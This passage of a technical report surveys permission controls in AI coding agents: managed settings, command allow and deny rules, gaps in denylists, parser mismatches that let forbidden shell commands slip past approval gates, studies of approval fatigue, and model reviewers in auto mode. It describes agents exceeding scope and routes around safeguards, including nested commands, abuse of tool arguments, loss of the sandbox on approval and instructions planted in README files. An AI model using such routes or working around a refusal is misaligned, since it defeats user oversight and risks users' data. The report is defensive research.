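| Deny | Allow, with only managed rules in force | The command runs without a question. |

The last row depends on the `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from user and project files. Administrators can use it to stop developers from approving commands for themselves, but Claude Code then also ignores any stricter rules that developers have added. An administrator who turns it on therefore has to supply every deny rule that the organisation needs.

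When rules conflict, OpenCode applies the last one that matches. It reads them in order from its built-in defaults, the chosen agent type, the user's configuration and the session. If a user denies `git push *` in the general configuration but then allows it for one session, the agent can push during that session. This makes temporary exceptions easy, but a deny rule doesn't guarantee that a command stays blocked, because a later rule can override it.

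For a few security settings, Claude Code accepts a stricter value from a lower level even if the organisation has chosen a looser one. For example, a developer can block the agent's file tools from reading outside the workspace even if the managed settings allow those reads. The developer can't loosen a managed restriction.

### What administrators can fix

Managed settings let an organisation apply the same limits to every developer. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives an example file that blocks reads of `.env` and a folder of secrets, disables bypass mode and makes Claude Code ignore developers' own permission rules. The file goes in a system directory on each machine. Organisations can also deliver settings through device-management software, Anthropic's web console or, on Windows, the registry.

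An organisation that uses more than one of these methods can lose part of its policy. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. Suppose a security team puts a policy file on every laptop to block reads of `.env`, and another team later uses the web console to choose a default model. The rule against reading `.env` no longer applies, because the console ranks higher than the file.

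Claude Code gives no warning when this happens, but its `/status` command lists the sources it skipped. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can set it to merge the sources instead. Merging also brings in allow rules from the lower-ranked sources, so Anthropic recommends merging only where administrators control every source.

No single way of delivering settings reaches every session. A file on a laptop does not apply to sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, which need settings from the web console. Console settings do not reach sessions that use Claude through another company's cloud. Claude Code checks the console hourly and device-management settings every 30 minutes, but it reloads a local file as soon as the file changes.

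Claude Code has separate switches for bypass mode and auto mode, so disabling bypass mode leaves auto mode available. Anthropic's example file disables only bypass mode. An organisation that wants a person to answer approval requests also has to set `disableAutoMode`, and one that wants an operating-system limit has to require the sandbox.

Codex keeps starting values in `config.toml` and limits in `requirements.toml`. A user can change the starting values for one session with a flag but can't override the limits, which an administrator sets. In the staff configuration that OpenAI (2026) published, `requirements.toml` rules out `danger-full-access`. OpenAI distributes its settings through its cloud service, macOS device management and local files, and they apply to the desktop app, the command line and the editor extension.

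Within those modes, the company makes some limits looser than the defaults for new users. It adds the `~/development` folder to the places Codex can write, so an agent working on one project can also change the others stored there. It lets commands reach approved domains and blocks `pastebin.com`, a text-sharing site. Its rules also let some routine commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that view proposed code changes on GitHub or read logs from a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that runs the company's software. The safety of these exceptions depends on how precisely the rules identify a command.

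## How command rules decide what runs without asking

The harness has to apply a command rule before the command runs, based on little more than the command's text. The text is a weak basis for the decision because the command's effect also depends on how the shell interprets it and what each program does with its arguments.

### From text to a decision

The model might propose `git status && git push origin main`, which shows the state of the repository and, if that works, uploads the main branch. The approval gate receives the command as one string and typically handles it in four steps.

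1. **Parsing.** A parser splits the string at operators such as `&&`, `;` and `|` into simple commands, each with one program name and its arguments. Here it produces `git status` and `git push origin main`.
2. **Matching.** The gate compares each simple command with the user's allow, ask and deny rules. A rule may give a program's name, the first few words of a command or a pattern with wildcards.
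3. **Combining.** The strictest result applies to the whole line. If the rules allow `git status` but ask about `git push`, the harness asks before it runs either command.
4. **Running.** If the result is "allow", or the user approves, the harness passes the line to a shell.

Without the first step, a rule that allows everything starting with `git status` would also allow the push. In the last step, all eight agents that Li tested in November 2026 pass the original string to the shell, not the pieces that the gate checked.

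In Claude Code's command rules, an asterisk can stand for any text at any position. One of Anthropic's example rules, `Bash(git * main)`, covers both switching to the main branch and pushing to it. The push is blocked in that example only because a deny rule for `git push *` takes precedence. Another example, `Bash(* --version)`, is useful for checking a program's version, but it puts no limit on which program runs.

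### Rules in Codex, OpenCode and Hermes

The table compares how three agents apply their rules, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, OpenCode's documentation and Nous Research's *Security*.

| | Codex, May 2026 | OpenCode, October 2026 | Hermes, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule matches | The first words of a command | The whole command, with wildcards | Patterns in the full text and in the commands found inside it |
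| If several rules match | The strictest applies | The last one applies | A refusal overrides any approval |
| If no rule matches | The sandbox and approval policy apply | It asks, but the default policy includes a rule that allows everything | The command runs |

A Codex rule lists the words that a command must start with. This one covers two git commands that developers use to inspect their work:

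```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", ["status", "diff"]],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ["git status --short"],
    not_match = ["git push"],
)
```

The `match` and `not_match` lines are tests that Codex runs when it loads the file, so the author can catch a mistake before the rule takes effect. They are useful because Codex takes the prefix literally. A rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed change on GitHub, doesn't match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`. If an allow rule fails to match, the user may get an unnecessary question, but if a rule that forbids a command fails to match, only the other controls can still stop the command. A rule that doesn't specify a decision is an allow rule by default.

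Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard, a nested command or a redirection, which sends output to a file, Codex treats the whole script as one argument to `bash` and checks that `bash` command against the rules. An allow rule for `git status` then can't approve the rest of the script. A rule that forbids `rm` doesn't match either, so the sandbox and the approval policy have to stop a deletion inside the script.

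OpenCode matches its patterns against the full text of each command its scanner extracts. The last matching rule applies, so users put the general rule first and exceptions below it. After all rules and saved approvals, OpenCode applies a separate list of policies that can only make the outcome stricter. An organisation's policies override a project's configuration. According to the October documentation for version 2, OpenCode no longer asks by default before accessing a path outside the project.

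Hermes runs a command without asking for approval unless it matches a pattern for dangerous actions. Barbaste and colleagues counted 47 such patterns in the July source code. Nous Research lists recursive deletion, changes to system configuration and stopping system services among the actions that require approval. By default, a model reviews these requests first and passes the uncertain ones to the user.

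Hermes refuses a short list of commands even in bypass mode, regardless of other settings or earlier approvals. It also refuses any command whose quotation marks it can't parse, because the part it misreads could contain a second command. Users can add their own deny rules, which also apply in bypass mode and inside containers. A user can therefore let the agent work without interruptions but still forbid force pushes.

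Before matching a command against its rules, Hermes undoes simple disguises, such as extra quotation marks inside a program's name. It also looks for commands that another program, such as `sudo`, would launch. Nous Research warns that this doesn't cover everything a shell can do, because variables, aliases, renamed programs and scripts can keep a forbidden action out of the text Hermes checks. For firm containment, Nous Research recommends operating-system permissions and an isolated environment.

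### What an "always allow" answer covers

A user who chooses "always allow" has seen one command, but the harness may save a rule that covers many. OpenCode limits how much the rule covers with a table of about 130 entries that gives the number of words to keep for each command. Barbaste and colleagues found that a language model had generated the table. The table keeps two words for `git`, so approving a commit with a particular message saves `git commit *` rather than permission for every git command. The rule still covers every option of `git commit`. It applies to that project until the user removes it, but can't override a deny rule in the configuration.

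When Codex asks to run a command outside the sandbox, it may propose a command prefix to allow, which OpenAI tells users to review carefully before accepting. Adding a command to the allow list from the terminal interface saves the rule in the user's rules folder, so it also applies in other projects. Matching commands then run without a prompt and outside the sandbox, though users may not realize that the rule does more than stop the prompts.

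In Hermes, the user can approve a command once, for the session or permanently. The permanent list in Nous Research's example contains the single word `rm`. Entries can also cover a class of dangerous commands, and these apply even in scheduled jobs that would otherwise refuse anything needing approval. Removing an entry doesn't immediately affect a running session, so Nous Research advises a restart if the user removed it for safety reasons.

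Hermes can also search past sessions for commands the user has approved often and suggest permanent rules for them. It never suggests rules for recursive deletion, `sudo` or changes to credentials. This exclusion is sensible because a hundred safe deletions of a build folder are little evidence that the next deletion will name the right folder.

### Why lists of forbidden commands have gaps

A denylist blocks the commands its author thought of and leaves the rest to other rules. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how much such lists miss, using 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects (1,000 for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex). One list, meant to stop the agent from printing `.env` files, blocked six familiar commands for displaying or searching a file, but not standard tools for copying and comparing files, which can also print the contents.

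Chen and Lin built a program called ShellSieve to find such omissions. For each command on a Debian Linux system, a language model read the command's documentation and proposed ways to use it for one of seven file operations, such as reading, writing or deleting. ShellSieve then ran each proposal in a sandbox and checked the result. To test reading, for example, it put a unique marker in a file and looked for it in the command's output. If a proposal failed, the model could repair it up to five times.

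Among denylists that tried to block a given operation, 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation, missed at least one command that could perform it. These figures are probably too low, because the model can't generate every method. They also depend on Chen and Lin's inference of what each denylist's author wanted to block from what the list did block. Some authors may only have wanted to prevent the most likely mistakes.

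Authors missed less popular commands more often, but most omissions involved functions that appear in short guides to the commands' common uses. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Authors may leave these versatile commands off their lists because developers need them.

Longer lists are a poor remedy. The lists would have needed an average of 217 more commands to block file reading completely and 54 more to block deletion. Many of those commands have ordinary uses that the agent would lose.

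UT Austin's slides fairly describe deny patterns as guardrails against accidents. A list that covers the usual ways of printing a password file will stop many careless reads. But even without an attacker, an agent whose command is blocked may try another one to finish its task, and the list may not cover that command.

Vendors' own lists can have the same problem. In auto mode, Claude Code keeps a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, such as Python and Bash, and sends them to the model reviewer even if a user's rule allows them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a text-processing tool that is present on every Unix system and can also start a shell. They reported this to Anthropic.

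### Two readings of the same text

Even a complete list can fail if the gate parses a command differently from the shell that later runs it. Adversa AI's *GuardFall* describes this mismatch in open-source agents, where a filter checks the raw text but Bash removes quotation marks and expands parts of the line before running it. According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), Adversa AI found ways past the filters of ten of the 11 agents, and only Continue blocked every test.

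OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that takes requests through several messaging channels. Between 22 and 24 February, its developers fixed three ways to bypass its list of permitted commands, each as a separate bug. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces all three to the assumption that OpenClaw could identify a command safely by parsing its text. In one case, its parser and the shell handled a line break inside quotation marks differently. The shell joined the text on either side and ran a nested command that the parser hadn't detected.

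### How ParseGap tests approval gates

Li's ParseGap tests whether the command text that a checker approves matches what the shell then does. It runs the vendor's unmodified checking code on a command and records the decision. It also runs the command in Bash, inside a container with no network, and records which programs start and which files change. If the checker allows a command whose effects break the policy, ParseGap counts a violation. It doesn't count commands as attacks if they have no forbidden effect when run, so malformed text can't affect a checker's results.

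The study covers Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Mistral Vibe, Qwen Code, Cline, Continue and Roo Code, in versions from November 2026. The main policy allows common tools for inspecting files and repositories but forbids lasting changes. Li tested it with 4,174 commands that had forbidden effects in Bash. The commands came from public security reports, manuals, templates and automatic variation.

Li found 17 distinct causes. Fifteen are faults in enforcement, and two are defaults that allow commands in headless mode. Most of the faults involve one of three kinds of mismatch between what a gate authorises and what happens.

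**The parsing gap** occurs when the checker and the shell interpret differently where one command ends or which words belong to it. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both use the open-source parser tree-sitter-bash and share one of its defects. When lines are arranged in a certain way, the parser treats a second command as part of the first command's arguments. Deny rules and Mistral Vibe's 15 extra checks for particular programs miss the second command because the parser doesn't identify it as a separate command.

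Qwen Code had a related fault that Li classifies separately. Its checker correctly found a nested command and required approval, but an allow rule for the outer command then changed the decision to "allow".

**The utility gap** remains even if the checker and the shell parse a command the same way, because many programs known for reading can also write files or start other programs. For example, a tool for removing repeated lines can write its result to a second file named in the command. The `git diff` command in the Codex rule above has an option to save its output to a file. Other tools accept small scripts, or take settings from variables placed before the command. A rule that checks only the program's name allows all of these uses.

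Li tested eight agents' checkers on 55 cases that used only permitted inspection tools to produce a forbidden effect, and every checker allowed some of them. Continue allowed 9, Mistral Vibe allowed 20, and the other six allowed between 39 and 47. Mistral Vibe's checks for particular programs evidently helped, but it still allowed more than a third of the cases.

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) had described this problem a year earlier. It reported that attackers could put harmful arguments into approved commands in three popular agents, which it did not name. It recommended sandboxing and a strict separation between a command and its arguments.

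**The confinement gap** occurs when the approval decision changes which operating-system limits apply. Li found it in Codex 0.171.0. With the read-only sandbox on and no allow rules, none of the 55 utility cases made a lasting change to a file. When Li kept the read-only setting but added allow rules for inspection tools, Codex's checker approved 39 of the 55 cases. If a command matches an allow rule, Codex also runs it without the sandbox. In ten live trials with the read-only setting and these allow rules, no sandbox process started and every forbidden effect occurred.

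This behavior follows from OpenAI's documented definition of "allow" as permission to run a command outside the sandbox without asking, though Li treats it as a defect. A careful reader of that definition can predict the result, but a user who chose read-only mode and allowed a few inspection commands to save time probably won't expect those commands to gain write access. The sandbox already lets inspection tools read files, so these rules add little for that purpose.

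Losing the sandbox matters a great deal in Codex because the default design relies on it to contain dangerous commands that the lenient text checks let through. Codex's standard classifier for dangerous commands judged 954 of 968 attack templates safe to run without confirmation. When Li ran those templates in the workspace-write sandbox, none made a change outside the workspace.

### From checker failures to real sessions

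A flaw in a checker matters only if an agent can be led to exploit it, so Li also ran all eight agents with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In sessions with configured restrictions, the forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek. The gates worked in all the control trials, which shows that they were switched on.

In six of DeepSeek's nine exceptions, the model made no shell call, so the gate wasn't involved. In two others, it wrapped the command in another command, which led Mistral Vibe to ask for approval. Only Qwen Code's gate blocked the original command. This happened once with each model, because a rule about editing files also covered output from a sorting tool.

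These prompts asked the model directly to run the test command, so the results show that the flaws can be triggered in real products, but not how often an agent would trigger them during normal work. Li also tested two of the agents more realistically, by placing instructions in a project's README file. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the forbidden effect occurred in all four OpenCode trials and all five Roo Code trials. With DeepSeek, it occurred in two of the four OpenCode trials and one of the five Roo Code trials.

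### How many flaws are public, and which have fixes

Li counted 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 that describe ways around shell approval. An advisory is a notice that describes a security flaw and, if possible, its fix. Fifty-eight of the advisories concern ten mainstream products, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. The other 113 concern OpenClaw alone.

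The total is a poor guide to how safe each product is. One mistaken assumption can lead to several reports, as with OpenClaw's three bugs from February, and a product that attracts more researchers or publishes more of its flaws will have a higher count. The 58 advisories for mainstream products still show that the problem isn't limited to one careless project.

Two advisories from October 2026 describe such flaws, only one of which has been fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, reports that Mistral Vibe's parser missed a command hidden in a variable's value. Mistral fixed this in version 2.25.4 on 12 September, a month before the advisory appeared. Roo Code's checker removes too much text before comparing a command with the rules, so a forbidden command can look like harmless text to print. This flaw will remain because the developers archived the project in May and no longer issue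 updates.

Li reported the ParseGap findings to the vendors and the parser's maintainers on 22 November 2026 and withheld the details needed to exploit unfixed flaws. The 90-day disclosure period ends on 20 February 2027. News coverage up to early December mentions no fixes, but some may already be out, because a vendor can release a fix before publishing an advisory, as Mistral did in September. Continue is also archived, so a fix for it is unlikely.

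Updates can fix individual flaws, but the general problem may remain. Li's study looked at Mistral Vibe 3.1.4, which came well after the September fix, and its parser could still miss a command in a different way.

### ShellPlan: running the command that was checked

Li's proposed repair, ShellPlan, removes the second reading. It replaces the usual gate and shell with one program that works in three stages.

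First, ShellPlan translates the command into a plan of programs, their arguments and the connections between them. It accepts only part of Bash's syntax and refers anything else for approval. Next, it checks each program against a description of permitted uses. For example, the tool that removes repeated lines may take one file name but not two, and a search tool may not use the option that starts another program. Finally, ShellPlan runs the programs directly, without passing any text to a shell. It checks arguments again after filling in variables. Approving a command never changes the operating system's limits.

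The argument checks matter as much as the single reading. An early version of ShellPlan without them still allowed 32 of the 55 utility cases. The finished version allowed none of those cases and none of the 4,174 attack commands overall.

To measure the downsides of this in practice, Li gave ten models a set of attack tasks and legitimate tasks under four conditions. Every request for approval was refused because no one was available to grant it, but the model could then try another way.

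| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 84 |
| A model reviewer | 6 | 87 |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 |

Agents completed 19 fewer tasks out of 100 with ShellPlan. The loss in ordinary work is probably smaller, because in 40 of the 100 runs the agent was deliberately asked to use shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and those runs account for 15 of the lost tasks. Stronger models also lost far fewer tasks. The six frontier models completed 56 of 60 tasks with ShellPlan, down from 60, and lost none of the standard development tasks. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40, down from 33. A stronger model can usually rewrite a blocked command in a form that ShellPlan accepts.

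ShellPlan's checks took about a millisecond per task, while the model reviewer took about six seconds. The security results need more caution, because Li designed both ShellPlan and most of the attacks. Two earlier rounds of review found 14 security faults in previous versions, and the final round still found a way to write to repository metadata in an unusual folder layout.

ShellPlan also can't control what a project's own code does once a test command starts. Li tried a policy that permitted `pytest`, which runs Python tests. ShellPlan admitted 398 commands under this policy, and 44 of them, all test runs, had effects the policy was supposed to prevent.

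### The price of a strict gate

A gate can avoid forbidden effects by asking about every command, but it is then of little use. Li measured this trade-off with 161 commands that only read data and 316 that do more. Asking about a read-only command is an unnecessary interruption, and approving any of the others is a mistake under the policy. The last column repeats the results of the harder test, in which permitted inspection tools have forbidden effects.

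| Gate | Unnecessary questions, of 161 | Mistaken approvals, of 316 | Utility cases allowed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0 | 219 | 44 |
| Qwen Code | 3 | 53 | 47 |
| OpenCode | 4 | 48 | 41 |
| Roo Code | 4 | 12 | 41 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 39 | 41 |
| Continue | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Mistral Vibe | 28 | 2 | 20 |
| Codex | 37 | 2 | 39 |
| ShellPlan | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Cline's figures for the first two tests come from its standard check, which Li couldn't set to the same policy as the other products. Among those other products, the gates that rarely interrupted the user made more mistakes. Mistral Vibe and Codex made two each, but they prompted the user to approve 17% and 23% of the harmless commands, respectively.

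Asking the user more often didn't always provide more protection. Codex interrupted the user most often but still allowed 39 of the 55 utility cases, while Continue asked half as often and allowed only 9. Codex's gate is strict about complicated shell syntax, which explains many of its questions, but it doesn't check what a permitted tool's arguments do.

ShellPlan does well in this comparison because its questions concern the features that make a command risky or hard to interpret, but that advantage depends on how an agent writes its commands. Li also replayed recorded work from real agents on tasks from two collections of software problems. In the first collection, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps without asking. In the second, it admitted none of 108, because the agent, OpenHands, began every command by changing to the project's folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. A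 user of that agent would have had to approve all of those harmless steps until ShellPlan could track the current folder.

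## Who answers an approval request: the user or a second model

Rules allow or block many actions in advance, but some requests still need an answer while the agent is working. Claude Code now sends most of these to a model reviewer by default instead of the user, and Codex users can choose a model reviewer too. The main argument for the change is that people become less attentive as they answer more requests, a problem called approval fatigue.

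### What approval rates can and cannot show

Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests, because most requests may be harmless. If 95 of every 100 requests are for commands the user wants, a user who reads each one carefully will approve 95, and a user who reads none will approve all 100. A test of attention therefore has to measure how users respond to requests they should refuse.

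Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and 110 got past both the tester and the reviewer.

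Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue among users of a coding agent, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even the early refusal rate was very low. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and developers may take more care with their own machines. Anthropic did not report false alarms for this test, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

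Users also avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and that by June 2026 almost half of active terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. An operating-system sandbox can reduce approval requests without removing all limits. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. This can work well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is much less useful against an action like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

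### What developers say about their own habits

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how carefully they reviewed generated code and how often they approved each of seven kinds of action without close review. The actions included reading secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services.

Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable, so careful code review is a poor guide to how someone handles approval requests. Code review may also come too late to help, because a command can send a password to an outside server without leaving any trace in the code.

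Developers who knew about the risks also tended to review actions less closely. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and answer more requests. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes, reported reviewing several risky kinds of action more closely.

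These answers describe habits, which aren't necessarily mistakes. Approving a familiar test command without studying it can be reasonable, and the survey didn't ask which commands people had already allowed through rules. The researchers also removed 251 of the 583 submissions because people had finished too quickly. The main result held separately in both recruited groups.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined how people decide on approval requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the requests were similar to earlier ones, so "after that, I stopped caring".

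About 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, while 62% would never grant access to sensitive data. These preferences can conflict because reading a file of passwords is also read-only access, so a user who checks read requests less carefully may approve one that exposes sensitive data.

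Both the interviews and the survey relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people may overstate how careful they are. In the survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% who said they read requests carefully.

### Letting users decide in advance

If people answer poorly when a request interrupts them, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant for one scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

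One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model reviewer let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Model reviewer | User-written rules |
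|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The user-written rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both attempts to read it without interfering with any required task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one.

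The model reviewer's 54% result also reflects the participants' decisions. Yan had generated the reviewer's decisions before the study, and the reviewer had sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A reviewer that detects every problem can still give weak protection if it leaves the final decision to someone who usually says yes.

The experiment is weaker evidence about developers, who can read a shell command better than these participants could and have real work at risk. The categories were broad, so "ask" may have been a sensible choice. Some of the unrequested actions were also mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which every participant with an "ask" rule approved. After correction for multiple comparisons, the user-written rules did reliably worse than approval of every action, but not reliably worse than the model reviewer.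 Late in recruitment, Yan also assigned new participants only to the group with user-written rules, which weakens the randomized comparison.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode reaches a decision, in roughly these steps.

1. **The harness applies the user's rules.** Deny and ask rules work as usual, but a broad allow rule, such as one for every Python command, doesn't let a command skip the review.
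2. **Routine actions go ahead.** File reads, searches and most edits inside the project don't need the reviewer. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project usually do.
3. **The reviewer makes a quick decision.** It answers yes or no in a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt. If it sees no problem, the action runs.
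4. **The reviewer reconsiders anything it flagged.** It gets the same material again, but this time it reasons about the case before it answers. Most of the flagged actions turn out to be harmless and go ahead.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so they can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, where injected instructions are most likely to appear. If the agent follows an instruction on a web page to send a password file to an outside address, the reviewer sees an upload that the user never requested, without seeing the page.

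Because the reviewer doesn't see tool outputs, it can't always check that an action matches the user's request. For example, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4127, the reviewer can't check whose job that is without the list of jobs a tool returned. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public before the agent pushes code there, and whether there is uncommitted work before the agent runs a command that could discard it.

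Under the reviewer's instructions, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even a clear request isn't enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Other checks cover material that the reviewer doesn't see. A separate detector scans tool output for injected instructions and warns the agent if it finds something suspicious. When the agent delegates work to a subagent, a reviewer checks the assignment, because the subagent's own reviewer would treat the main agent's instructions as the user's. The reviewer that checked the assignment also checks the subagent's actions before the results go back to the main agent, but at that point it can only add a warning.

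### What happens after a refusal

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. Repeated blocks return an interactive session to manual approval. They ended a headless run in the first version of auto mode, but headless runs now continue.

A reviewer can also fail to answer. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the agent's ordinary model requests. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code denies the action if this review times out or its result is unreadable. A network problem can therefore stop the agent's work, but it doesn't let unreviewed actions through. If the server doesn't offer reviews for a session, Claude Code sends its own request to a reviewer.

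Letting the agent continue after a refusal makes false alarms tolerable, because the agent can often finish the task another way. It also leaves unclear what the refusal covered. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. A user can click "deny" to stop the agent from reading a password file, but can't use that button to rule out every action that needs the password.

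### Reviewers in Codex and OpenHands

Codex's automatic reviewer, Auto-review, serves a different purpose because Codex's sandbox is on by default. Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits normally run without review, and Auto-review handles requests to go beyond them. A command that deletes source code inside the workspace therefore usually isn't reviewed.

The Codex reviewer also gets more information. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reads shortened tool outputs and can run its own read-only queries. For job 4127, it could look up the owner. But an attacker can use the extra text to target the reviewer directly.

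Codex's reviewer rates how well the user's request authorises an action and how much harm the action could do. It then weighs the two ratings, so it may allow an action with a low authorisation rating. If it refuses, the agent gets a notice and can try something else. If it returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.

In OpenHands, the acting model first rates the risk of each action it proposes, and separate analysers can overrule that rating. Self-rating takes little extra computation because the model already has the context. The separate analysers matter most when the model has misunderstood a command, because it will probably misjudge the risk as well, or when it has accepted an attacker's instructions, because it may rate them as safe.

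### How often auto mode makes mistakes

Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it later. Auto mode missed 17% of them. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 ordinary tool calls by company employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. All of these figures are for the launch version, whose reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default reviewer is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer's instructions and the information it receives.

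Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful. Auto mode would be expected to miss about three of the harmful actions (17%) and block the rest. It would also block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions (0.4%). Fewer than a third of its blocks would then stop something harmful, even though it would make a mistake on fewer than one action in 200.

The balance depends heavily on how common harmful actions are.

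| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Expected misses | Expected false alarms | Share of blocks that stop a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 40 | 9% |
| 20 | 3.4 | 40 | 29% |
| 100 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The example also shows why auto mode decides in two steps. In Anthropic's test, the quick first step alone missed 6.6% of the harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. With 20 harmful actions in 10,000, that would mean one miss and about 850 false alarms. The second step, which reconsiders the flagged actions, removes about 810 of those false alarms but lets about two more harmful actions through.

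In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to a force push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic's engineers tried to fix this with better instructions, but found no change that helped enough to justify the other errors it caused. They advise against using auto mode in place of careful human review for important infrastructure.

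Anthropic later compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is suggestive, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own modes, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

### What outside tests found

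Yang and colleagues tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The requests deliberately leave some limits unstated. One asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The benchmark allows deleting only the user's own, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's as well, and the reviewer approved.

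| | Claude Code 2.1.311 | Codex 0.164.0 | Qwen Code 0.26.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Authorised actions blocked | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Out-of-scope actions approved once the request stated the scope | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Authorised actions blocked once the request stated the scope | 2% | 3% | 2% |

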